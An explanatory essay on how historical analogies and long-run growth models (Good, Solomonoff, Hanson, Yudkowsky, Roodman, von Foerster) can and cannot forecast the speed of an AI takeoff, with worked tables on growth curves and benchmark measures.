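# Using history to forecast a fast AI takeoff, and how far such forecasts can reach

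## What an AI takeoff is and what a forecast of one must state

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes takeoff speed from timelines, which concern when AI will reach human level. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years, but CeSIA reserves "fast" for days or even hours, so two forecasters who both predict a fast takeoff may mean periods that differ a hundredfold. Speed is also separate from smoothness, since very rapid progress can follow a predictable curve and slow progress can include a sudden leap.

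The argument behind the idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever, and he expected such machines to design all the machines that came after the first. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The early steps are hard to dispute, but the explosion is open to doubt, because a machine that can design a better successor may need ten years to do it, and each improvement may be harder to make than the one before.

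Good's mechanism is a feedback loop, a process whose output raises the rate of further output. Researchers now use "intelligence explosion" to mean a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. An explosion could fall short of a full takeoff if progress sped up and then stalled near human level, and a takeoff could occur without an explosion if progress continued past human ability at its present pace.

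Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that by 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code inside the companies that build them. At Anthropic, one of these companies, the share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

### Four kinds of growth

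How much a feedback loop accelerates growth depends on how strongly each gain contributes to the next. The four hypothetical quantities in this table all start at 1.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | no finite value |

The linear quantity gains 1 each year. The exponential quantity doubles each year, so its doubling time (how long it takes to double) stays constant. Under super-exponential growth the doubling time keeps shrinking. The super-exponential quantity in the table doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third and grows fivefold in the fourth. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth whose equation reaches infinity at a finite date, here the end of year 4. This is hard to foresee from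 the early rows, because at year 3 the hyperbolic quantity only equals the linear one and is half the exponential one.

Economists often model growth of this sort with a single equation, dA/dt = kAᵖ, where A is the quantity, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and p sets how strongly the present level drives further growth. Growth is linear when p = 0, exponential when p = 1, and hyperbolic when p is above 1. (The hyperbolic column has p = 2 and k = ¼.) No value of p gives super-exponential growth that stays finite at every date. The philosopher Toby Ord drew attention to this gap in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which gives dA/dt = A log A as an equation whose solution outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. A forecaster who sees growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third therefore has no basis for calculating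 a date at which the quantity becomes infinite.

The standard example of hyperbolic growth in AI comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the field. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed is doubling every two years when AI systems take over the research that produces the doublings. These AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so after the first doubling they work twice as fast. The second doubling then takes one year, the third half a year, and so on.

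| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time elapsed | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times the start |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 10th | about 34 hours | 3.996 years | 1,024 times |

The total creeps towards four years and never exceeds it, however many doublings one adds.

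The original figures were slower and less tidy. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years under human effort alone, and that someone spent a steady amount each year on artificial computer scientists. His equations reach infinity after 4.62 years if a year's spending would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists. With a tenth of that spending they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth they take 21.51 years. Solomonoff wrote that infinite values usually mean the equations have broken down, and he concluded from the 11-year case only that the community's capacity would grow by a factor of at least 100.

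In the simplified example, the doubling time equals the generation time because every trip round the loop yields exactly one doubling. Generation time is how long one trip round a feedback loop takes, whatever the size of the gain. Suppose a laboratory needs six months to build each new AI system, and three successive systems are 2, 4 and 16 times as capable as their predecessors. The generation time stays at six months, but the doubling time falls from six months to three months and then to about six weeks, because the third system's gain amounts to four doublings in six months. A forecaster who reports only the doubling time leaves out the generation time, which engineers may be unable to shorten. Ord showed that growth through such a loop cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

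### What a usable forecast must fix

A usable forecast of an AI takeoff states which quantity will change, the scale for measuring it, the threshold it will cross, the date by which it will cross it, and the conditions under which the forecast applies. A prediction of "a fast takeoff" alone is too vague for events to refute.

World output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, is an obvious candidate for the quantity, since statisticians already measure it and have estimates going back many centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used it to define a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. But output responds late. A new AI capability raises it only after companies have designed and tested products, built factories and won customers from established firms, whereas a laboratory can use the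 same capability in its own research at once. A government might also keep its best systems secret, and a system might cost too much for ordinary business but still be worth its price in a laboratory or a war. A doubling within four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, and the takeoff could be over by the time statisticians recorded such growth.

There is some precedent for power shifting before world economic growth clearly rises. By 1700 European powers ruled large parts of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although growth in world output was barely outside its old range. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because Europe itself had already changed. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times its rate over the previous five centuries, so an observer watching Britain would have seen a warning sign that was missing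 from the world total. The equivalent for AI is to measure the most advanced systems directly.

The same progress can correctly be described as linear, exponential or levelling off, depending on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have gained points at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, so people call their progress linear. Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic, and that the same progress is exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ignoring draws, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 under the usual Elo formula. A program that starts level with its opponent and gains 400 points a decade therefore has odds of 10 to 1 after ten years, 100 to 1 after twenty and 1,000 to 1 after thirty. Over the same period, the percentage of games it wins rises from 50 to 91, then 99, then 99.9, which looks as if progress has almost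 stopped.

Measures of general AI ability have the same problem. One often-quoted measure is the time horizon used by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In principle, that length could rise to infinity while the share of tasks done correctly rose only to 100%. Ord therefore interprets an infinite horizon as perfect reliability at one kind of computer work, which is far short of unlimited intelligence. Taking logarithms weakens claims about infinity less than claims about exponential growth, because if a quantity reaches infinity at some date, so does its logarithm.

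The older forecasts show why the threshold, the date and the conditions matter as well. Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Because he gave both a threshold and a date, we can tell that the forecast failed. Solomonoff's dates depend on a budget. Cutting the spending to a hundredth delays his infinity point by almost seventeen years, so quoting a date without the budget would misreport him. Chan and colleagues count time from the full automation of AI research, which gives no calendar year until someone dates that event. They also leave a precise test for an intelligence explosion to future work.

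### A sample question and a way to measure it

The question "By the end of 2029, will AI progress run at ten times its 2026 pace?" has a threshold and a date. Reaching that pace would not require a new kind of growth curve. Ord notes that if AI merely ran the existing curve ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress each year. A "yes" would be strong evidence of an intelligence explosion, though people would still have to check that AI research by AI systems was the cause. It would not show that AI had already gone far beyond human ability. The question is also unconditional, so if governments or companies held AI research back until 2030, the answer would be "no", even if the technology would have allowed a "yes".

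The quantity and the scale are still missing. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model scores higher if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and that a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Epoch AI uses a statistical fit to estimate the scores and the difficulties together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

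The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has since risen in a straight line by 14 points a year. If we take 14 to 15 points a year as the pace of 2026, ten times that pace is 140 to 150 points a year, or about 12 a month. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored about 10 points higher than its o1-mini, released in September 2024, so a gain that took seven months would have to happen in less than one. Because companies release models at irregular intervals, a rise of 70 points within some six-month window would be a fairer test than the rise in a single month.

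The main weakness of the index is that nobody knows how much research a point represents. The statistical fit determines the scale, and ten points near the top may take far more or far less work than ten points lower down. The meaning of "ten times the pace" also depends on the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the Epoch AI paper behind the index, estimates that better software cuts the computation needed to train a model of given ability about sixfold each year. Ten times that pace could mean a sixtyfold saving each year, or a sixfold saving every five weeks, which compounds to a factor of about 60 million over a year. A steady rise in points corresponds to a saving that compounds, so ten times the pace on the index means a sixfold saving every five weeks. Measured this way, a forecaster who expects a sixtyfold saving each year is predicting little more than a doubling of the pace.

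The index also has practical gaps. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, and it scores a model only when it has results from at least four benchmarks. A company that kept its best system for internal research could therefore speed up greatly without moving the index. Once models solve nearly everything in the hardest tests, the index can no longer separate a good model from a much better one, and progress at ten times the present pace would exhaust new tests far sooner. A low reading in 2029 could then reflect either slow progress or a shortage of hard tests, so a forecaster who relies on the index needs to say in advance how to tell which.

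## Choosing past cases and testing whether they compare

No AI takeoff has happened, so anyone forecasting one from history has to decide which past events resemble it. A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster treats as comparable, and a base rate is the share of those cases with a given outcome. A forecast based on that record is called an outside view, while an inside view is based on the details of the case itself, such as a project team's plan.

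The working paper *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw this difference while helping to design a course on decision-making for Israeli schools. His colleagues predicted that they would need 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal for the ministry. Kahneman then asked the team member who knew most about such projects to think of comparable teams. The team member recalled that about 40% of them had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years, and Kahneman's own team went on to take eight years.

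The reference class in that story is easy to agree on because curriculum projects are much alike, but most of the argument about an AI takeoff is over which class to use.

### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff in a series of blog posts. Both expected drastic change. Hanson's reference class was the few past transitions after which growth ran much faster, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, and he expected AI to bring another. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to improve its own software until it had far surpassed everyone else. They disagreed about what anyone can justifiably infer from the past about such an event.

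Hanson's case rested on the argument that people can easily invent new mechanisms and concepts, so they should first test them on familiar matters, where mistakes show. They should then rely on the ones that pass when reasoning about unfamiliar matters. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote in a post that Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Hanson also expected that people would argue AI was an exception to the historical record, much as investors had once argued that the old rules did not apply to internet companies.

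Yudkowsky replied that a pattern fails when its cause changes. He borrowed the argument from the economist Robert Lucas, who wrote in 1976 about the Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Economists had observed this trade-off while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect rising prices, and the curve shifted. The "Lucas critique" is the general lesson that a forecaster should model the causes behind a pattern whenever someone is about to change them.

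Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. People usually plot the doublings against calendar time, but the engineers who produce them have always thought at human speed. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the engineers were minds running a million times as fast. They would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and through a period as long as that from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. It is hard to believe they would still need eighteen months for each new generation of chips.

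That argument is persuasive about the direction of the change but barely helps to estimate its size. Fast thinkers would still have to wait for factories and experiments, and chips may become harder to improve. Yudkowsky admitted that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions. The critique also applies only when the cause of progress changes, so extrapolating from past progress was sound as long as people did all the research. The Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues report suggest that this has begun to change.

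Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to handle a cause that probably matters but that nobody has measured. Hanson based his picture of the future on software copies of human minds, because economists know a good deal about how human workers behave. Yudkowsky thought extra copies would matter least, larger or faster minds more, and better-designed minds most. He accused Hanson of leaving out everything that would raise the estimate. Hanson replied that every model has to omit something, and that omitting a factor doesn't mean calling it negligible. Both complaints are fair, because Hanson's method gives too low an estimate if the missing factors are large, and Yudkowsky's method includes them but has no record to check them against.

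Yudkowsky also objected to picking one historical curve and treating it as typical. Computer chess alone supplies two, one for computing power and one for software. Making a fixed program steadily stronger takes exponentially more computing power, which suggests slow progress. But Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, and a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Better software had more than made up for a fivefold cut in computing power. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a causal model that would fit all the known curves, and he presented finding one as an open problem.

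### How much disciplined analogy helps

People who use analogies tend to stop at the first one that suits them. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, its officials relied only on the example of the British port of Milford Haven. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

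The published version of *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports a test of whether a fixed procedure does better. Green and Armstrong sent experts short descriptions of real conflicts, disguised so that few would recognise them, with three to six possible outcomes for each. The eight conflicts included a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, noted the similarities and differences, rated each conflict's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its ending to one of the possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong then took the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy as the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one.

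| Basis of the forecast | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts with only one analogy | 38% |
| Experts with two or more analogies | 56% |
| Experts with two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

In 22 cases experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies. They were right 25% of the time, whereas the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time. Forecasts that pooled all the analogies were about 40% accurate, which was worse than relying on each expert's closest one. Long experience of managing conflicts did not improve accuracy.

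The 60% is less reliable than the 46% because it comes from only 23 forecasts, and people who can recall several similar conflicts may already understand the subject better. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random. Accuracy varied widely between conflicts. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 92% of the time about the dam, but they were less accurate than unaided judgement on the nurses' dispute (57% against 73%), and only 8% were right about the takeover bid, where guessing would have given 25%.

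These conflicts resemble an AI takeoff only loosely. Strikes and takeover bids happen often, and people bargain in them for much the same reasons each time, so the Lucas critique hardly applies. The experts could also draw on disputes that they or people close to them had lived through. Forecasts based on such experience were right 49% of the time, compared with 37% for those based on second-hand accounts. Nobody alive took part in the Industrial Revolution, so 37% is the better guide, and it is only five points above unaided judgement. The experts also chose from a short list of undated outcomes, while a takeoff forecast has to give a quantity and a time.

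A later test used a technological case and found less benefit from analogies. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami asked business students to choose which of five bands would contain the number of scientific objectives a disguised European space mission would achieve. Working unaided, 12 of 53 students (22.6%) picked the right band, compared with 12 of 44 (27.3%) who first thought of analogies. Discussion groups did much better, at 57%, but there were at most eight of them, they had two hours instead of 15 minutes, and many members had already seen the question. A forecaster can take from both studies the habit of searching widely and fixing the rule in advance, without expecting any particular gain in accuracy.

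### A procedure for testing an analogy

The following procedure combines that habit with Yudkowsky's demand for causes.

1. Name the cause that is supposed to carry over. "AI is like electricity" names none. "Firms must reorganise before a new technology pays" does.
2. Check that this cause operates in both cases.
3. List the known differences that cut against the conclusion.
4. Add cases that point the other way.
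5. Change the reference class and see whether the answer survives.

The table applies the first four steps to four popular comparisons. Several entries draw on *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025), which compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and fifty years of computing.

| Past case and usual conclusion | Proposed shared cause | Does it operate in AI? | Difference that cuts against the conclusion | Case pointing the other way |
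|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution: takeoff will be fast | Small changes to a mind's design greatly increase its power | Partly: developers do alter the design and size of models | Natural selection did not favour technology, while developers already reward useful abilities | Chess hardware: steady gains in strength take exponentially more computing power |
| Industrial Revolution: change will be vast but take generations | Machines take over labour, and owners rebuild production around them | Yes, for much routine mental work | Steam engines did not design better engines | Nuclear weapons, which created a danger to civilisation within a few years |
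| Electricity: benefits will arrive slowly | Users must reorganise before they gain much | Yes in most firms, much less in a laboratory that uses its own AI | Suppliers can deliver software without rewiring a factory | The internet, which transformed media and commerce within about two decades |
| Computing: progress will stay exponential | Engineers keep finding ways to make computation cheaper | Yes: AI developers benefit from the same falling costs | The engineers were human throughout | The speed of single processors, whose regular growth broke down in 2004 |

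The fifth step separates claims that depend on which cases are in the class from claims that do not. All four cases are compatible with the claim that a new way of working or thinking can have enormous effects. The claim that a takeoff will be fast holds up only if human evolution stays in the class. The other three cases support the opposite claim, that change will take decades, but they are not independent. People did the inventing in all three, so if AI systems take over research, the same objection weakens them all. They therefore count as closer to one case than to three.

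Makrehchi faces this difficulty on a larger scale. He reviews seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and finds that societies eventually absorbed each into new institutions. None was a "singularity", a break after which familiar laws and trends stop applying. Humans remained the most capable inventors in all seven cases, so the cases are useful evidence about how societies adapt under that condition, but they cannot show what happens when it no longer holds.

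### Human evolution worked through

Human evolution is the only case in the table in which minds themselves changed, so people who expect a fast takeoff often cite it. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and roughly six times as much prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that helps with planning. The difference in power is far larger, since no number of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of one person. If a modest change in brains once produced a vast change in power, a modest improvement to an AI system of roughly human ability might do the same.

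Yudkowsky attributes only a small part of the difference to brain size and most of it to better algorithms, meaning the ways a brain processes information. Strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a larger version of an early ancestor's brain had been enough, humans would have appeared much sooner.

Yudkowsky also argues from the pace of human evolution. If intelligence became harder and harder to improve, each step in human ancestry should have taken far longer than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step to *Homo erectus* from the smaller-brained *Australopithecus*. Natural selection is also very slow. A single mutation that raises fitness by 3% needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or some 19,000 years at 25 years a generation, while a programmer can design a mechanism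 with hundreds of working parts in a day. He reasons that if such a slow process made steady progress on intelligence, minds that deliberately improve themselves should progress much faster, and faster still as they improve.

The fossil evidence supports this argument only weakly. Skulls show the size of a brain but very little about its algorithms. Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison of intervals oversimplified, and notes that selection for intelligence was probably growing stronger over the period, which would hide any rise in difficulty. The most impressive gains also all come from a single species, and we could only have observed a planet where intelligence evolved.

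Paul Christiano made a different objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals survive and reproduce, which for the ancestors of chimpanzees had little to do with inventing tools or doing science. Large gains in those abilities could therefore remain within easy reach for millions of years without natural selection favouring them. Once the skills behind technology began to help with survival, a small further change in brains brought a huge change in power. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start, so they should make the easy improvements as they go, and a slightly worse version of each impressive system should come before it.

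Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap came from a change in how learning accumulates. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning dies with them. Once people could teach one another in detail, each generation started from what the last had learned, and knowledge grew far faster than genes could change. Developers already train AI models on a large body of human writing, so this gain cannot surprise us a second time. Yudkowsky had already listed as an open question in 2013 how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees came from individual intelligence and how much from a one-time gain in the ability to accumulate knowledge.

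Both objections are incomplete. Developers usually train models on a substitute for what they want, such as predicting the next word of a text, so a small change could still bring out a valuable ability that training had neglected. Copies of an AI model might also share what they learn more fully than people can. But developers test their models constantly and earn money from any new ability they find, so they now seem unlikely to miss a gain as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans.

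The comparison between ape and human brains supports only a modest conclusion. Getting from one to the other took several million years of better algorithms and roughly a fourfold increase in size, not a hundredfold one. That counts against any theory that steady gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware. It doesn't show whether an AI takeoff would last months or decades, because the pace of evolution depended on the length of animal generations, and AI research has no comparable constraint. The feedback loop itself is a better argument for a fast takeoff, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees.

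### How the choice of class settles the answer

A forecaster who skips the fifth step can reach almost any conclusion while claiming to take the outside view. Hanson's class of economic transitions leads to a forecast of a much faster economy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, which leads to a forecast of smooth exponential progress through and beyond human ability. One participant in an online discussion grouped the whole idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Someone who prefers to forecast a sharp break can choose the origin of life.

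Yudkowsky's test for a reference class is whether the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. If it does, the outside view should work less well, and one symptom is that everybody finds a different class obvious. This is a good reason to distrust precise answers, including Hanson's estimate that the next economy would double within a month to a year. But the test is also convenient for anyone whose preferred forecast has no precedent, and Yudkowsky conceded that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspect form of argument.

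Two people can even make opposite forecasts from the same data. The physicist Theodore Modis collected much of the material on long-term change that Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near*, his 2005 book predicting that human and machine intelligence would merge in the 2040s. Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. He argues that a new technology always takes over from the old, so the whole series keeps rising exponentially. Modis thinks the series is the steep middle part of one large S-curve. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so no one can tell from their shared data who is right. Kurzweil has said they differ over how long the levelling off will take.

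Both approaches have misled forecasters. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling rate of coal extraction, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at around 72%, though he warned that this estimate was only notional. By early 2025 the American figure was about 92% and still rising.

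Fisher and Severini (2025) tell the story of Kurzweil and Modis in *Making AI Inevitable*, which argues that the dispute over AI's future rests largely on views of history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who do not. They say the two camps disagree on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how long a period a technological forecast may cover, and whether innovation will accelerate, continue steadily or stall. They argue that scientific proof cannot settle any of these questions, and that detailed knowledge of present systems does not qualify anyone to answer them.

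Their argument also weakens the common workaround of asking experts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's historical reasoning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied on surveys of AI researchers instead. Fisher and Severini reply that many of those researchers may have absorbed the same view of history. If so, their answers may rest on someone else's choice of reference class. The more recent survey also had a response rate of only 31%, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

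*Making AI Inevitable* interprets what prominent writers have argued, so it does not measure how much of the disagreement better data would resolve. It probably overstates the role of outlook, because measurement can partly settle whether innovation is speeding up or stalling. Fisher and Severini themselves cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. We can also observe whether AI systems are doing AI research, which is the cause that separates the rival classes.

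Makrehchi proposes five tests for whether AI still belongs with earlier technologies, and two of them bear on takeoff speed. One is whether simple trends still predict the performance of AI models. A positive result could be falsely reassuring, because an explosion might also follow a predictable curve. The more useful test is whether AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight, since people oversaw the improvement of steam, electricity and computing. The research that AI systems already complete at Anthropic does not meet that description, because people still supervise it. A forecaster can state in advance what share of AI research would have to be unsupervised to make those three cases too unlike AI to use, and then watch for it.

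## Extrapolating from the long-run growth of population and output

Forecasters who distrust hand-picked analogies sometimes extrapolate the whole economic record instead. Growth in world output has sped up over the last ten thousand years, but researchers disagree about how. If the growth rate jumped a few times from one steady level to another, a fast AI takeoff could bring one more jump, and a forecaster would have to guess its size from the earlier ones. If the growth rate rose continuously, the fairly steady growth of the past century is the anomaly, and a return to the old curve would bring explosive growth within decades.

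Both readings rely on reconstructed figures. Before about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so scholars estimate early output by multiplying a guess at the population by a fixed income per person. For 10,000 BCE, they multiply 4 million people by $400 a year to get $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. By 2019 output was about $74 trillion.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) argues that growth sped up in separate jumps. Hanson found that a blend of three exponentials, or "modes", each with its own constant doubling time, closely fitted 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC. For comparison, he added the growth of animal brains as a fourth, earlier mode.

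| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145-fold |

The speed-ups are similar in size. Dividing the industrial doubling time by each one gives a next growth mode in which the economy doubles every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson wrote in the abstract of the December 2000 version that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode might appear within a century.

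The three past speed-ups only weakly support a forecast of the next doubling time. If we measure them in doublings and treat them as random draws from a bell curve, the usual statistical formula gives a 95% range of about three and a half days to seven weeks. If we leave out brain growth, which isn't a kind of output, only two speed-ups remain, and the range widens to between an hour and a half and seven years, which would be no speed-up at all. Even these ranges assume that all the transitions came from one stable process. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky concedes that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, though he finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

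The timing is even less certain. If each mode multiplies output by about as much as earlier modes did, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got 2067 and 2075 by counting how many times each mode itself doubled while it was dominant. When he tested the method by fitting it only to data up to 1900, it gave almost the same industrial doubling time (6.4 years) but put the crossover to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates speeds better than dates.

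Growth since then has also been slower than Hanson's equation implies. At a crossover in 2020, the equation implies that the economy grows at the average of the farming and industrial rates, doubling about every 12.5 years. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

Hanson's paper is more useful for what it suggests about warning signs. A new growth mode should exist on a small scale, already growing at its own fast rate, before it is big enough to affect the economy's overall growth. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output took around a century to double in 1750, but by 2000 it was doubling about as fast as the number of journals. An observer in 1750 could in principle have found the economy's later growth rate in the growth of journals. Such signs are hard to recognize because many things grow faster than the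 economy for a while and, as Hanson noted, they almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them.

### One accelerating curve

The economist Michael Kremer proposed the standard mechanism for the rival reading in 1993. In a poor farming society, better technology feeds more people instead of making each person richer. Every person has some chance of having a useful new idea, so a larger population produces more ideas. Ideas also aren't used up when they spread, since a farmer who copies a neighbour's plough takes nothing from the neighbour. More people therefore mean faster technical progress, which feeds more people. If the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, the population follows the growth equation from the first section with p = 2, which is hyperbolic.

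*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), applied the idea to world output since 10,000 BCE. Earlier curves had treated history as a smooth path with errors scattered around it. Roodman instead let chance events such as plagues and inventions affect later growth. His best fit has p at about 1.55, which is less explosive than Kremer's version but still hyperbolic. Starting from the output of 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

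Under the model, the chance that no explosion ever comes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure deserves little weight, because it holds only if the equation is right. When Roodman ran the same model forward from 10,000 BCE, the median date for the explosion was 1527.

Roodman's stronger argument is that ordinary economics contains the same instability. Economists usually describe output as the product of labour, capital, skills and technology. Robert Solow's standard model from the 1950s lets people invest output in capital but assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model, so it predicts steady growth. Roodman let people invest output in technology as well. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of everything and, every generation, adds to each stock as many units as it produces in a year.

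| Generation | Units of each input, including technology | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1st | 2 | 4 |
| 2nd | 6 | 36 |
| 3rd | 42 | 1,764 |

Doubling the workers and machines doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again. If technology stayed at one unit, output would grow exponentially (1, 2, 4, 8). The acceleration comes entirely from using output to develop new ideas.

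Roodman did not expect infinite output, because real innovations take time to spread. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up to his model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He took the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable, and thought AI was the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

Output has already started to fall short of his forecast. The smooth version of his curve puts output in 2026 at about $133 trillion in 1990 dollars, growing by 8 or 9% a year. If output has actually grown by 3% a year since 2019, it would be about $90 trillion.

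### The prediction for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) made the best-known forecast from a hyperbolic curve. In *Doomsday*, they predicted that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They supposed that a larger human population would grow faster, because people can communicate and work together against nature. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a bottle.

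They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In 1960 there were 66.87 years to go. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.8 billion. The table compares this and later values with the actual population.

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
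| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6.1 billion |
| Mid-2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | 96 billion | about 8.2 billion |

The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fit had a margin of error of about five and a half years either way. But the curve differed from the historical estimates by only about 7% on average, over a period that included several technological revolutions. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300.

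For thirty years after publication, the formula's forecasts looked too low, because the actual population stayed above them until the mid-1990s. The failure was visible in the growth rate about a quarter of a century earlier. The formula required the rate to keep rising, to 3.7% a year by 2000, but it peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved.

Until the twentieth century, extra food largely led to more people, and so to more inventors. That loop broke because parents chose smaller families as incomes rose and child deaths fell. From then on, growth mostly raised living standards. Von Foerster and colleagues had thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to reduce average family size to just above two children, which is roughly today's world average.

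The curve could not have lasted long in any case. Under the formula, each doubling takes about half the time left before the population becomes infinite, so by 2020 the population would have had to double in three and a half years. The human generation time, in the sense used in the first section, is far too long for that, and nobody could shorten it.

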